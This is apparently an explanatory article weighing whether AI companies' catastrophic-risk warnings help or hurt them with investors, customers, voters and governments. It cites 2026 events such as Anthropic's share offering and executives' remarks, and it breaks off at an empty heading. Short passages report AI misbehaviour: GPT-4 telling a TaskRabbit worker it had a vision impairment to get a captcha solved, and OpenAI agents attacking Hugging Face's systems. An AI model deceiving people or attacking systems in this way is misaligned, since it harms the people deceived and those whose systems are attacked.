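# Do Catastrophic-Risk Warnings Help or Hurt AI Companies Commercially?

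## What the warnings say, and who hears them

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publicly warn that such systems could cause mass harm, escape human control or even cause human extinction. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement of this kind by an AI company or its leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has given such warnings since 2015. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several essay-length warnings.

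Companies rarely advertise that their product may kill people, and cigarette makers print health warnings because the law requires it. The leaders of AI companies have mostly volunteered their warnings, and have done so while raising money. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the same investors in its share prospectus that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They may have bought shares because of such warnings or in spite of them, and the price alone does not show which.

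Observers disagree about how the warnings affect the companies that give them. Some hold the sales-pitch view, that a warning benefits the company by making its product look powerful. Serazio (2026) argues this in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Others hold the backfire view, that a warning loses the company trust, customers, capital or political support. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* takes this view, arguing that AI's founders should not be surprised when the public believes them. The split-audience view is that the same warning helps with some listeners, such as investors, and hurts with others, such as voters.

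### Five forms of warning

The best-known warning is a signed, 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released on May 30, 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and noted that no leader of Meta had signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including executives, researchers and engineers. Some were university scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, so the warning did not come only from people with an AI product to sell. The statement names no company, and its signatories did not promise to take any action.

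In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei sets out the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider the situation as a national security adviser would. He says that disaster is not inevitable and that humanity's odds are good. But his argument depends on his forecast that AI systems this capable could be one or two years away. A reader who finds the danger plausible has therefore also accepted that Anthropic may soon have something extraordinarily valuable to sell.

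The third form is a danger notice attached to a particular model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had decided against general release, largely because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a milder warning than that decision might suggest. The company judged that catastrophic risks "remain low", though it called it alarming that the industry was heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safeguards. The abstract also advertises a "striking leap" in test scores, so the document serves as both a danger notice and a product announcement.

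Disclosure to investors differs from the other forms because a company has little choice about it. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that any company that starts selling shares on Wall Street must set out its risk factors, the dangers to its business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list, made public on October 26, 2026, included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

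Finally, a company can call for AI development to slow down, as Anthropic did in early June 2026. It said that Claude was writing 80% of its code and that the models were increasingly able to design their own successors. One of its co-founders wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced systems, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Amodei made a more detailed call in September, and within days Altman and Elon Musk of xAI issued their own warnings. Such calls go further than the 2023 statement because a company that asks everyone to slow down may be asked whether it will slow down itself.

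### Catastrophe and jobs

Leaders of AI companies also warn that AI will put people out of work, and much of the evidence cited in this debate concerns that warning rather than warnings of catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls three of the five dangers he describes security risks: AI systems acting against human interests, terrorists or other small groups using AI to destroy, and states or companies using it to seize power. He discusses economic disruption in a separate section, where he repeats a forecast from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

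The two kinds of warning give listeners different reasons to act. A manager who hears that AI can do the work of junior staff may buy the product to save on wages, while a junior employee who hears the same claim learns of a threat to their income. The claim that AI might escape human control offers the manager no saving and threatens the employee no more than anyone else. So a backlash from voters who fear for their jobs does not show that talk of extinction hurts AI companies, and orders from companies hoping to cut wages do not show that it sells software.

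Speakers and critics often combine warnings about lost jobs with warnings about catastrophe. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on government policy that asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net at the same time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for a British campaign group, treats forecasts of lost jobs and of extinction as part of the same history of self-serving exaggeration. Capital Brief similarly complains that founders have told people AI "could replace them or worse". A listener's reaction to such a mixed message doesn't show which part caused it.

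The line between catastrophe and lesser harm is less sharp. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills, and a wave of cyberattacks could do enormous damage without killing anyone. Anthropic's announcement counts as a catastrophic-risk warning because the company tied it to larger dangers to come, but it is a borderline case, and a customer could easily have read it as a statement only about computer security.

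### The four audiences

Investors provide capital, and their bids for shares set the price at which a company can raise more. They can also sell their shares or decline to buy. They care about future profit, and a warning can change their estimate of it. The warning may raise the estimate by increasing perceived capability, which is how powerful people believe a system is, regardless of what it can actually do. It may also lower the estimate by drawing attention to the risk of lawsuits, new laws or a forced shutdown.

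Business customers provide revenue, and those that build their operations on a model need a supplier that is dependable as well as capable. They can delay a purchase, ask for stricter contract terms or go to a rival. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could lead customers to do some of these things. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not extinction, but a customer unsettled by a warning would have the same options.

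Members of the public are also customers, though each spends little. They matter more as citizens, who can trust or distrust a company and vote for politicians who promise to restrain the industry.

Governments both buy AI systems and regulate them. Besides contracts, a company hopes for regulatory goodwill, meaning that officials and legislators are willing to treat it favourably or leave it alone. A government that withdraws its goodwill can stop buying from the company and also restrict what it sells to other customers.

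A company cannot easily address one of these audiences without the others listening. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was about slow-moving political institutions, but Axios immediately predicted that critics would call its proposals a marketing ploy or an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asks how lawyers would describe this danger in the coming share offerings. The audiences also watch one another, so an investor who gives no thought to extinction may still sell if a warning seems likely to bring new legislation.

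### Compared with silence

Judging whether a warning helped or hurt a company means comparing what happened after the warning with what would have happened over the same period if the company had kept silent. Researchers can observe only the first. Suppose a company's revenue doubles in the year after its chief executive warns of extinction. The warning helped if revenue would have grown by half without it, but hurt if revenue would have tripled.

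The missing outcome is hard to estimate mainly because warnings and better products tend to arrive together, often from the same cause. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The second is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Faster improvement both worries cautious executives and attracts customers, so warnings and sales would rise together even if no customer had heard a warning.

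Comparing companies that warn with companies that do not is a weak test of whether warnings help commercially. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising and differs from Anthropic in so many other ways that its later results are a poor guide to what Anthropic would have earned by staying silent. It is also unclear what silence would have meant, because researchers resign and speak to the press, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face become public. A chief executive who said nothing in September 2026 would have been silent during a loud public argument, and that might have hurt the company too. The law requires a company to disclose its risks in a share prospectus, so the realistic alternative to a vivid warning there is a duller one.

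The answer can also depend on whether we mean commercial gain for the company or for the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. Customers who accept this have a reason to prefer a careful supplier, which Anthropic presents itself as, but legislators who accept it have a reason to restrict every supplier. The company that warned could then win a larger share of a smaller market. Rivals may instead benefit from the excitement about powerful AI while the company that warned attracts the suspicion. A company's reputation is also affected by what its competitors do, and Ortutay reported that Anthropic counts a serious accident with any advanced AI system, including a competitor's, among the dangers to its business.

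Calls to slow down widen this gap between company and industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A lab can issue warnings without giving up anything in this game, but it may lose customers to the others if it slows down alone.

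### Sincerity and profit

A commercial motive does not prove that a warning is false, and an honest belief does not prove that it is not marketing, though much of the public argument assumes one or the other. An executive who is truly afraid of AI may attract investors by saying so, or may lose customers. A speaker who believes none of it may profit from the warning, or may misjudge the audience and frighten buyers away. A warning's effect on sales therefore does not show whether the speaker believed it.

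In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed rules for everyone. The objection is about interests and power, so it would stand even if Amodei's concern were genuine, which Karpf grants for the sake of argument. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's public statements about risk have brought accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation in the company's favor.

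A warning can also be sincere but mistaken. The analysts interviewed for ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about how likely AI is to escape human control and kill on a large scale, and a company's share price is not evidence for either side. Outsiders can examine a company's conduct. Economists' signalling models give conditions under which a speaker's sacrifice is evidence of belief and talk alone is not.

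## The case that warnings help sell AI

The argument that fear can sell a technology is older than ChatGPT and began as a complaint about technology's critics. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, defines it as criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. One of the paper's examples is Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Research gives little reason to think that software can read emotions so well, so Merkley's worry made the product sound better than it was. The historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", which Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023)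 explains as problems that it would be nice to have.

Joseph Bernstein made a similar point about Facebook. When critics said that disinformation on the site had swung elections, an advertiser could take that as proof that Facebook can persuade anyone of anything. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who quotes Bernstein in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, applied the idea to OpenAI in April 2023 and concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing". Unlike Facebook's critics, though, Sam Altman was spreading alarm about his own company's work.

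Weiss-Blatt drew on Brian Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023). Merchant argued that the chief executive's repeated public worries about his own product served OpenAI's marketing in two ways. They made ordinary users curious enough to try the service, and they made corporate managers, who control far larger budgets, afraid of being left behind. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often automated their factories because they expected competitors to do so, whether or not the machines were useful. But part of Merchant's evidence was an OpenAI paper on how many jobs its models could affect, so his argument applies more to warnings about jobs than to warnings about extinction.

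In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI companies' catastrophic-risk warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adds that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks a company that believed its own warnings would stop building. In a PBS interview, *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that warnings might make a company's technology seem more important, help it recruit engineers who share the fear, and lead to rules that hold back its rivals. But he said he didn't know which of these mattered most, and that Silicon Valley's habit of talking this way explained more than any of them. Newport is often cited for the view that the warnings are a sales pitch, but he holds only a weak version of it.

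### Danger as evidence of power

Serazio, a professor of communication, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a similar argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, writing that a company's claim to have a civilization-destroying technology "implicitly certifies its immense power". They compare the alarm over AI with what sociologists call a moral panic, in which officials and newspapers typically exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. With AI, the people spreading the alarm are also selling the product. Luccioni and LaCroix add that protesters who treat AI as a single, nearly autonomous force unintentionally help the companies, an example of what Vinsel calls criti-hype.

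A warning can persuade a listener that AI is useful only if the listener believes it and thinks the danger comes from the system's general ability. Danger alone doesn't imply usefulness, since a virus can kill millions of people without being able to do any office work. The listener must also lack better evidence. Someone who can try a model for $20 a month learns more about its abilities from an afternoon's use than from an essay about extinction, so warnings should matter most to people judging systems that nobody outside the company can test yet. Investors often have to judge such systems.

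A warning is evidence that a company is close to an extraordinarily powerful system only if such companies are more likely than others to issue one. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is in that position. If a company close to such a system would issue a warning 80% of the time, and a company with nothing special would do so 40% of the time, then hearing a warning should raise the investor's estimate to 33%. If both kinds of company would warn 80% of the time, the estimate should stay at 20%. Warnings should therefore persuade only people who don't think of them as a sales pitch. Investors who agree with Merchant or Serazio should ignore them, unless they expect other investors to be impressed.

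### The size of the prize

Investors want to know how much money a technology could make as well as how well it works. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and asks, "What else would all that capital be paying for?" The writer Cory Doctorow has a similar suspicion in a 2026 book, which Ethics Unwrapped summarises in *Enshittification Comes for AI*. He thinks AI companies talk about the end of the world so that investors will see their products as "disruptive", the kind of technology that lets one company pull ahead of its competitors and take most of the profits.

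This reasoning can justify a very high price even when success is unlikely. A 5% chance that a company will be worth $20 trillion is worth $1 trillion today, ignoring the delay and anything the company would be worth in the other 95% of cases. A warning that raised investors' estimate of that chance to 6% would add $200 billion. Newport told PBS that people care a little less about a company's current revenue when they think it may be building the most powerful tool ever made.

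But money has value to an investor only if the world survives, so the warning must make AI seem powerful enough to transform the economy without making disaster seem likely. The investor must also expect this particular company to keep the profits, even though rivals could compete them away and a frightened government could take control of the technology. In the example above, a one-in-six chance of a new law wiping out the gains would cancel the whole $200 billion.

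### The careful builder

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* "a pitch deck too". The magazine describes Anthropic's claim to be the responsible company as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. It adds that the threat of Chinese competition makes investing feel patriotic. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, a listener may conclude that the money and contracts should go to the people most worried about it.

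Admitting a danger can also make a speaker more believable on other subjects. Amodei seems to have thought about this. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI executives write about the future, quotes his 2024 explanation of why Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. One reason he gave was that companies that talk about those benefits "can come off like propagandists". A reader who shares that distaste will probably trust a company more when it volunteers bad news, and may then believe its claims about curing diseases.

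For a warning to help the company that gives it, the listener must believe that the danger is real, that companies differ in how carefully they handle it, and that this company is one of the careful ones. That may be enough to persuade an investor or a recruit. A customer needs another reason, because buying from the most careful laboratory gives no more protection from human extinction than buying from the most reckless one. Warnings appeal to customers only if they believe that a company that is careful about catastrophe will also be careful about ordinary things, such as keeping data private and services running.

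### Free coverage

The system card that OpenAI released with its model GPT-4 in 2023 described how GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a captcha, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It hired the person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on two television programmes and in the New York Times as evidence that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the story against the transcripts and found that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. OpenAI's published version left out these details.

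No law required OpenAI to publish the story, and Quanta Magazine suggests that companies volunteer such material because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". The Markup's *Apocalypse Not* (2024) raises the possibility that the apocalyptic talk may be just marketing to win attention. But it acknowledges that people have always loved stories about the end of the world, so newspapers might have covered the subject heavily even if the companies had said nothing.

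Free coverage helps a company only if the audience remembers who made the product and is more impressed than repelled. The audience gasped when Harari told the captcha story on *The Daily Show*, but Quanta Magazine does not report whether any of them then signed up for ChatGPT. Much of the publicity may also go to AI in general, in which case OpenAI's competitors benefited too.

### Huang on selling the cure

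Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, 2026 that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch some products. He asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* presented this as a dismissal of recent fears about AI in general, in a week when an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned of extinction, but the conference remarks it quotes are about cybersecurity. Huang had separately rejected warnings of extinction in July, calling them "complete nonsense".

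Huang's pitch works only on a customer who believes the threat is real, expects to be a target, and thinks the company giving the warning also sells the protection. That could well describe a bank that has just heard how good AI models are at breaking into computers, and Anthropic did offer Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work. The pitch does not work for extinction, because no firm can buy protection from that for itself. A seller can also profit from a problem without having invented it, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face.

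Huang has a commercial interest in calming people, since Nvidia sells more chips if governments restrict AI less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was promoting his own interests but was probably a genuine optimist too. Likewise, the executives Huang was criticising could be serving their own interests by warning about AI and also be sincerely worried about it.

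### Seventeen days

The most striking evidence for the view that warnings are a sales pitch is the timing of a funding round. Seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The New Republic points out this timing and calls it "not coincidental".

Investors had other reasons to buy, since Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly. A company's valuation is its annual revenue times the multiple of revenue that investors are willing to pay. If that multiple was 25 both before and after the essay, and revenue doubled in the meantime, the valuation would double even if the essay had no effect. A higher multiple would not prove that the essay had an effect either, because investors pay higher multiples for companies that are growing faster.

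The timing also weakens the case that the essay raised the price. Investors usually take weeks or months to negotiate a round of this size, so they may have largely agreed on the price before they could read the essay. Anthropic may have timed the essay to help close the deal, but that would only show that Anthropic expected it to help, and Anthropic could have been wrong.

Warnings and funding rounds were also both common enough to fall close together by chance. Suppose a company issues six prominent warnings a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in 2026, at least 17 days apart. Then 102 days of the year fall within 17 days after a warning, so a funding round on a randomly chosen day has a 28% chance of falling in one of those periods. The New Republic gives a second example, a new Anthropic warning that appeared on the same day as a report of the company's next funding round, but it does not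 look for warnings that no funding followed or for funding that followed good news. Anthropic was also seeking money in 2024, when Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how well things could go, which a critic could have called a pitch to investors with more justification.

### Why some companies keep quiet

Many AI companies have not warned of catastrophe. If such warnings sold AI, we would expect most companies to issue them, because firms tend to copy tactics that work. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Huang, who has probably gained as much from the AI boom as anyone, mocks the idea. Executives at the largest technology companies have mostly promised great benefits and manageable risks.

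Defenders of the sales-pitch view can reply that companies need different things. Meta and Nvidia have large profits from other products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outsiders to invest in AI that does not exist yet. Claiming to be the careful builder also helps a company less if everyone does it, so a company may do better by leaving that role to a rival. And a company that says nothing still benefits if its competitors' warnings make all AI look powerful. These are reasonable points, though the first does not easily explain Mistral, a French start-up that has also depended on outside money and has mostly not issued such warnings. They also narrow the view to a claim that warnings help some companies, in some positions, some of the time.

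A commenter on Newport's post raised a related difficulty by pointing out that fossil-fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their product was dangerous and worked hard to hide it. The best reply is that the dangers in other industries were not evidence of quality. Smokers don't enjoy cigarettes more because they cause lung cancer, and a truck doesn't tow better because it can catch fire. But an AI system that can break into a power station can probably also find the bugs in a customer's software. The sales-pitch view depends on this link between danger and usefulness, which Newport's comparison with Ford leaves out.

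The companies' paid advertising is stronger evidence against the idea that warnings help sell AI. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials. Some promised entrepreneurs efficiency and empowerment, and others showed AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Serazio regards the commercials and the doomsday talk as parts of one large sales effort. That may be right, but the companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach ordinary households, which suggests that they do not expect fear to sell subscriptions.

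Serazio says that the doomsday talk is part of the sell, "intentional or not". Gary Marcus makes a similar argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He says that people who warned that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most tasks, was close wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. If sincere warnings can sell AI too, evidence about motives doesn't show whether warnings help sales. Defenders of the view have to show that the warnings changed what people bought.

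### What we should see if the view is right

If warnings help sell AI, investors should pay more for a company after it warns than they would have otherwise. Its shares, if publicly traded, should rise by more than the market on the news, as long as the warning contains new information and no other important news arrives at the same time. Shares in close competitors might also rise if the warning makes all advanced AI look powerful. If the benefit comes from being seen as the careful builder, the company that warned should get most of the gain.

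If warnings help sell AI, sales should grow fastest among buyers who have heard them and cannot easily test the product themselves. Buyers should give the model's power as a reason for choosing it, and few should delay buying or ask for tougher contract terms because of the danger. A rush of new users after a frightening news story would fit Merchant's account, but it would be stronger evidence if those users were still paying months later.

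The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different messages and compares their answers. If warnings help sell AI, people who read a warning of catastrophe should rate the AI system as more capable than people who read nothing, and should be more willing to buy it or invest in it. If only their rating of its capability rises, the warning impresses people but doesn't increase demand. The experiment also needs a third group, who read that the system is extremely capable, with no mention of danger. If that group is as willing to buy as the group that read the warning, the company could have made the same sales without the warning.

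## The case that warnings hurt, and the view that it depends on the listener

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued repeatedly that frightening people about AI does harm. In January 2026 he said on the *No Priors* podcast that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He argued that when 90% of the messaging is about doom, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* notes that he also credited the pessimists with saying many sensible things.

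In March a host of the All-In podcast asked Huang what he would have told Anthropic's board during its dispute with the Pentagon. In the episode, *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), Huang praised the company's wish to warn people but added that "warning is good, scaring is less good". He distinguished the two by evidence, and said that predicting catastrophe without evidence could do more damage than people think, now that technology leaders' words carry so much weight. By that test, Anthropic's report on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview was a warning, because the company had tested the model, while the 2023 statement on extinction was closer to scaring. But the test makes it hard to justify any warning about an event that has never happened, however good the reasoning behind it.

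By late April, Jensen Huang was saying that chief executives who make such predictions have a "God complex". Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, reports that he called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. As an example of the harm, Huang said that frightened students could choose other careers, causing a shortage of software engineers.

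Huang was talking about damage to the industry and the country, and he did not say that Anthropic loses money by warning. In the March conversation he thought Amodei's revenue forecasts for Anthropic were too low. In January he wondered aloud whether executives describe the end of the world to governments to get rules that "suffocate startups", which would help established companies. So Huang's complaint is compatible with Anthropic profiting from its warnings while they harm others.

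David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said more bluntly in March that company leaders were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that at Davos in January he had called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that 1,200 different state laws could lose America the AI race. But in November 2025 he had claimed that a billionaire-funded network, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", was behind public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). If outside campaigners created the distrust, AI companies would have faced it even if their leaders had kept quiet.

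Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in April 2026 that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reports that the authorities found a manifesto in which the suspect warned of human extinction. Altman wrote afterwards that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). The manifesto does not show that any executive's words inspired the attack, because many people outside the companies also warn of extinction.

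Several AI chief executives told Axios privately in March that they feared opposition to AI could grow strong enough to drive a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 presidential election. Axios does not name them or report that they blamed their own warnings. In August, after Senator Bernie Sanders called on AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, a reporter asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed. Only one gave a direct answer, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The others were unwilling to either join or reject a ban movement.

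### How fear could cost a company money

The main argument that warnings backfire is political. A warning makes people afraid, frightened people trust AI companies less, and low trust makes restrictions popular. Politicians then pass laws or refuse permits, which raises the companies' costs or stops them from building. A warning hurts the companies in this way only if every step happens.

The first step is doubtful for catastrophic-risk warnings. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, by Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Claims about human extinction largely failed, while claims about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng still thinks that exaggerated fear leads to bad laws, and compares AI with nuclear power, which he says public fear stifled,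 leading to millions of deaths from air pollution. But he blames oil companies for stirring up that fear, and frightening people about a competitor's product is much safer for a business than frightening them about its own.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in February that most voters wanted to go slow on AI and did not trust business. People who distrust a company are unlikely to let it police itself. A frank warning might instead make a company seem more honest than its rivals, but voters who believe its leaders could still want strict laws.

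Restrictions can be expensive. If a company has borrowed $10 billion at 8% interest to build a data center, each year that local opposition keeps the building closed costs it $800 million in interest, plus the lost sales. Lehane told Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) in May that AI companies could get crushed by bad politics. But a law that applies to every company may hurt a large one less than its small competitors, which is why critics suspect regulatory capture.

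Fear might also put off buyers and investors directly. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) predicts that AI companies may regret their tone after they go public and must turn "AI haters into customers". The article also describes a 20-year-old student who feels she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even though it goes against her ethics. People like her still pay for AI, but they may switch if they find a product they resent less. Huang's claim about investment looks weaker, since Anthropic raised $30 billion the month after he made it. It might have raised more without the warnings, but there is little sign that they frightened away investors as a group.

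Governments may also believe a company's warnings and treat the company as a threat. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson considers the government's decision to stop working with Anthropic after their dispute over military uses of Claude. He imagines a private company that develops nuclear weapons and then tries to dictate terms to the US military. The United States, he writes, would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). To the extent that AI is as powerful as Amodei says, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military. The venture-capital firm a16z tells a similar story about an imaginary company, McBombalds, that keeps its own nuclear arsenal and assures the government that its managers can be trusted.

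Thompson's argument and the sales-pitch view both depend on listeners believing that Anthropic may soon control a decisive technology. That belief gives an investor a reason to buy Anthropic's shares and a defense secretary a reason to take control of the company. But Anthropic had also refused to allow some military uses of Claude, so the warnings alone did not start the dispute. The Pentagon might have punished any important supplier for such a refusal. The warnings may have made the dispute more serious, and they certainly gave the company's opponents a good argument.

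### Interests on the other side

Huang, Sacks and Lehane all stood to gain if the warnings stopped, Huang most clearly. Amodei has compared AI to enriched uranium, which a country does not freely export, and Huang called the analogy "lunacy", according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026). Nvidia had been lobbying for more than a year to sell more chips to China. Huang told All-In that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing, but that it had since received some export licenses and was preparing to ship there again. If officials accept Amodei's analogy, Nvidia loses sales in the world's second-largest market, while Anthropic loses nothing and may gain from weaker Chinese competition.

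Sacks wanted lighter regulation and was defending an administration that had promised it. Lehane's job is to win political fights for OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers and investors. Altman had the same competitive interest when he called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing", and he had signed the extinction statement himself three years earlier. These interests are a reason to check their claims against other evidence, but they don't make the claims false. A chip seller who is losing orders may notice the effects of fear sooner than a professor would.

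### Catastrophe or jobs

Much of the criticism is about warnings of lost jobs. Axios lists four remarks beside Sacks's complaint, none of them about extinction: Amodei's forecast for white-collar work, his comment that Claude might be conscious, Altman's prediction that people will one day pay for AI like a utility, and a claim by Alex Karp of the software company Palantir that AI will weaken the economic and political power of highly educated voters. Angelo's account of Lehane's criticism also begins with forecasts of lost jobs, although the attack on Altman's home had more to do with extinction. Huang's January and March remarks were clearly about catastrophe, but his example of the missing engineers was about jobs.

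The public's complaints in the spring were also mostly about other things. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists jobs, electricity prices, the growing wealth of the rich and damage to the environment. It opens with a graduation speech in Florida, where the crowd booed when a property executive called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". She was already praising AI, so a more cheerful tone would not have prevented the booing.

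Executives seem to have drawn the same distinction between lost jobs and catastrophe. By June many had stopped predicting in public that AI would replace workers, according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. Yet Amodei, Altman and Musk all warned of catastrophe in September. If companies choose their words for commercial reasons, this suggests they thought talk of lost jobs hurt them more than talk of catastrophe did. They may also have kept warning about catastrophe because they believed it, even if it hurt business.

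The best evidence that a catastrophic-risk warning can set off the political reaction the backfire view predicts also came in September. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could end humanity, his message drew 142 million views on X. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* later reported that members of both parties were calling for regulation within about two days. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in the AI race, said that guardrails were needed. But Coxon was attacking the AI companies, not speaking for one, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington. A calmly worded essay by a chief executive might not have had the same effect, and Amodei had made similar warnings for years with less stir.

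### One message, two audiences

The split-audience view is that warnings help companies with some audiences and hurt them with others. Axios argued in March 2026 that talk of immensely powerful and dangerous AI suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which is "an effective message for fundraising but a scary pitch to consumers". The article adds that the message may also appeal to large business customers. When Karp told the public to accept disruption for the sake of military strength, for example, investors could infer that the government would need Palantir.

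Investors and voters can react differently even if they believe the same thing. Suppose an investor and a voter both conclude that advanced AI has a 20% chance of creating enormous profits and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Both would suffer in the disaster, but only the investor owns a share of the profits, so the voter would bear the risk for someone else's benefit. Lehane's proposal that AI companies share their wealth, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents, would give the voter some of the investor's reasons to accept the risk.

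Axios cites Anthropic's $30 billion funding round as an example of the view that the effect depends on the listener, but the round is equally weak evidence for this view and the sales-pitch view. Most of the article's other examples are about jobs and economic disruption rather than catastrophic risk. The view is also easy to fit to past events, since investors were enthusiastic about AI and voters were not, whatever the companies said. To test it, researchers would have to check whether the same warning moves investors and voters in opposite directions.

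### When a gain becomes a loss

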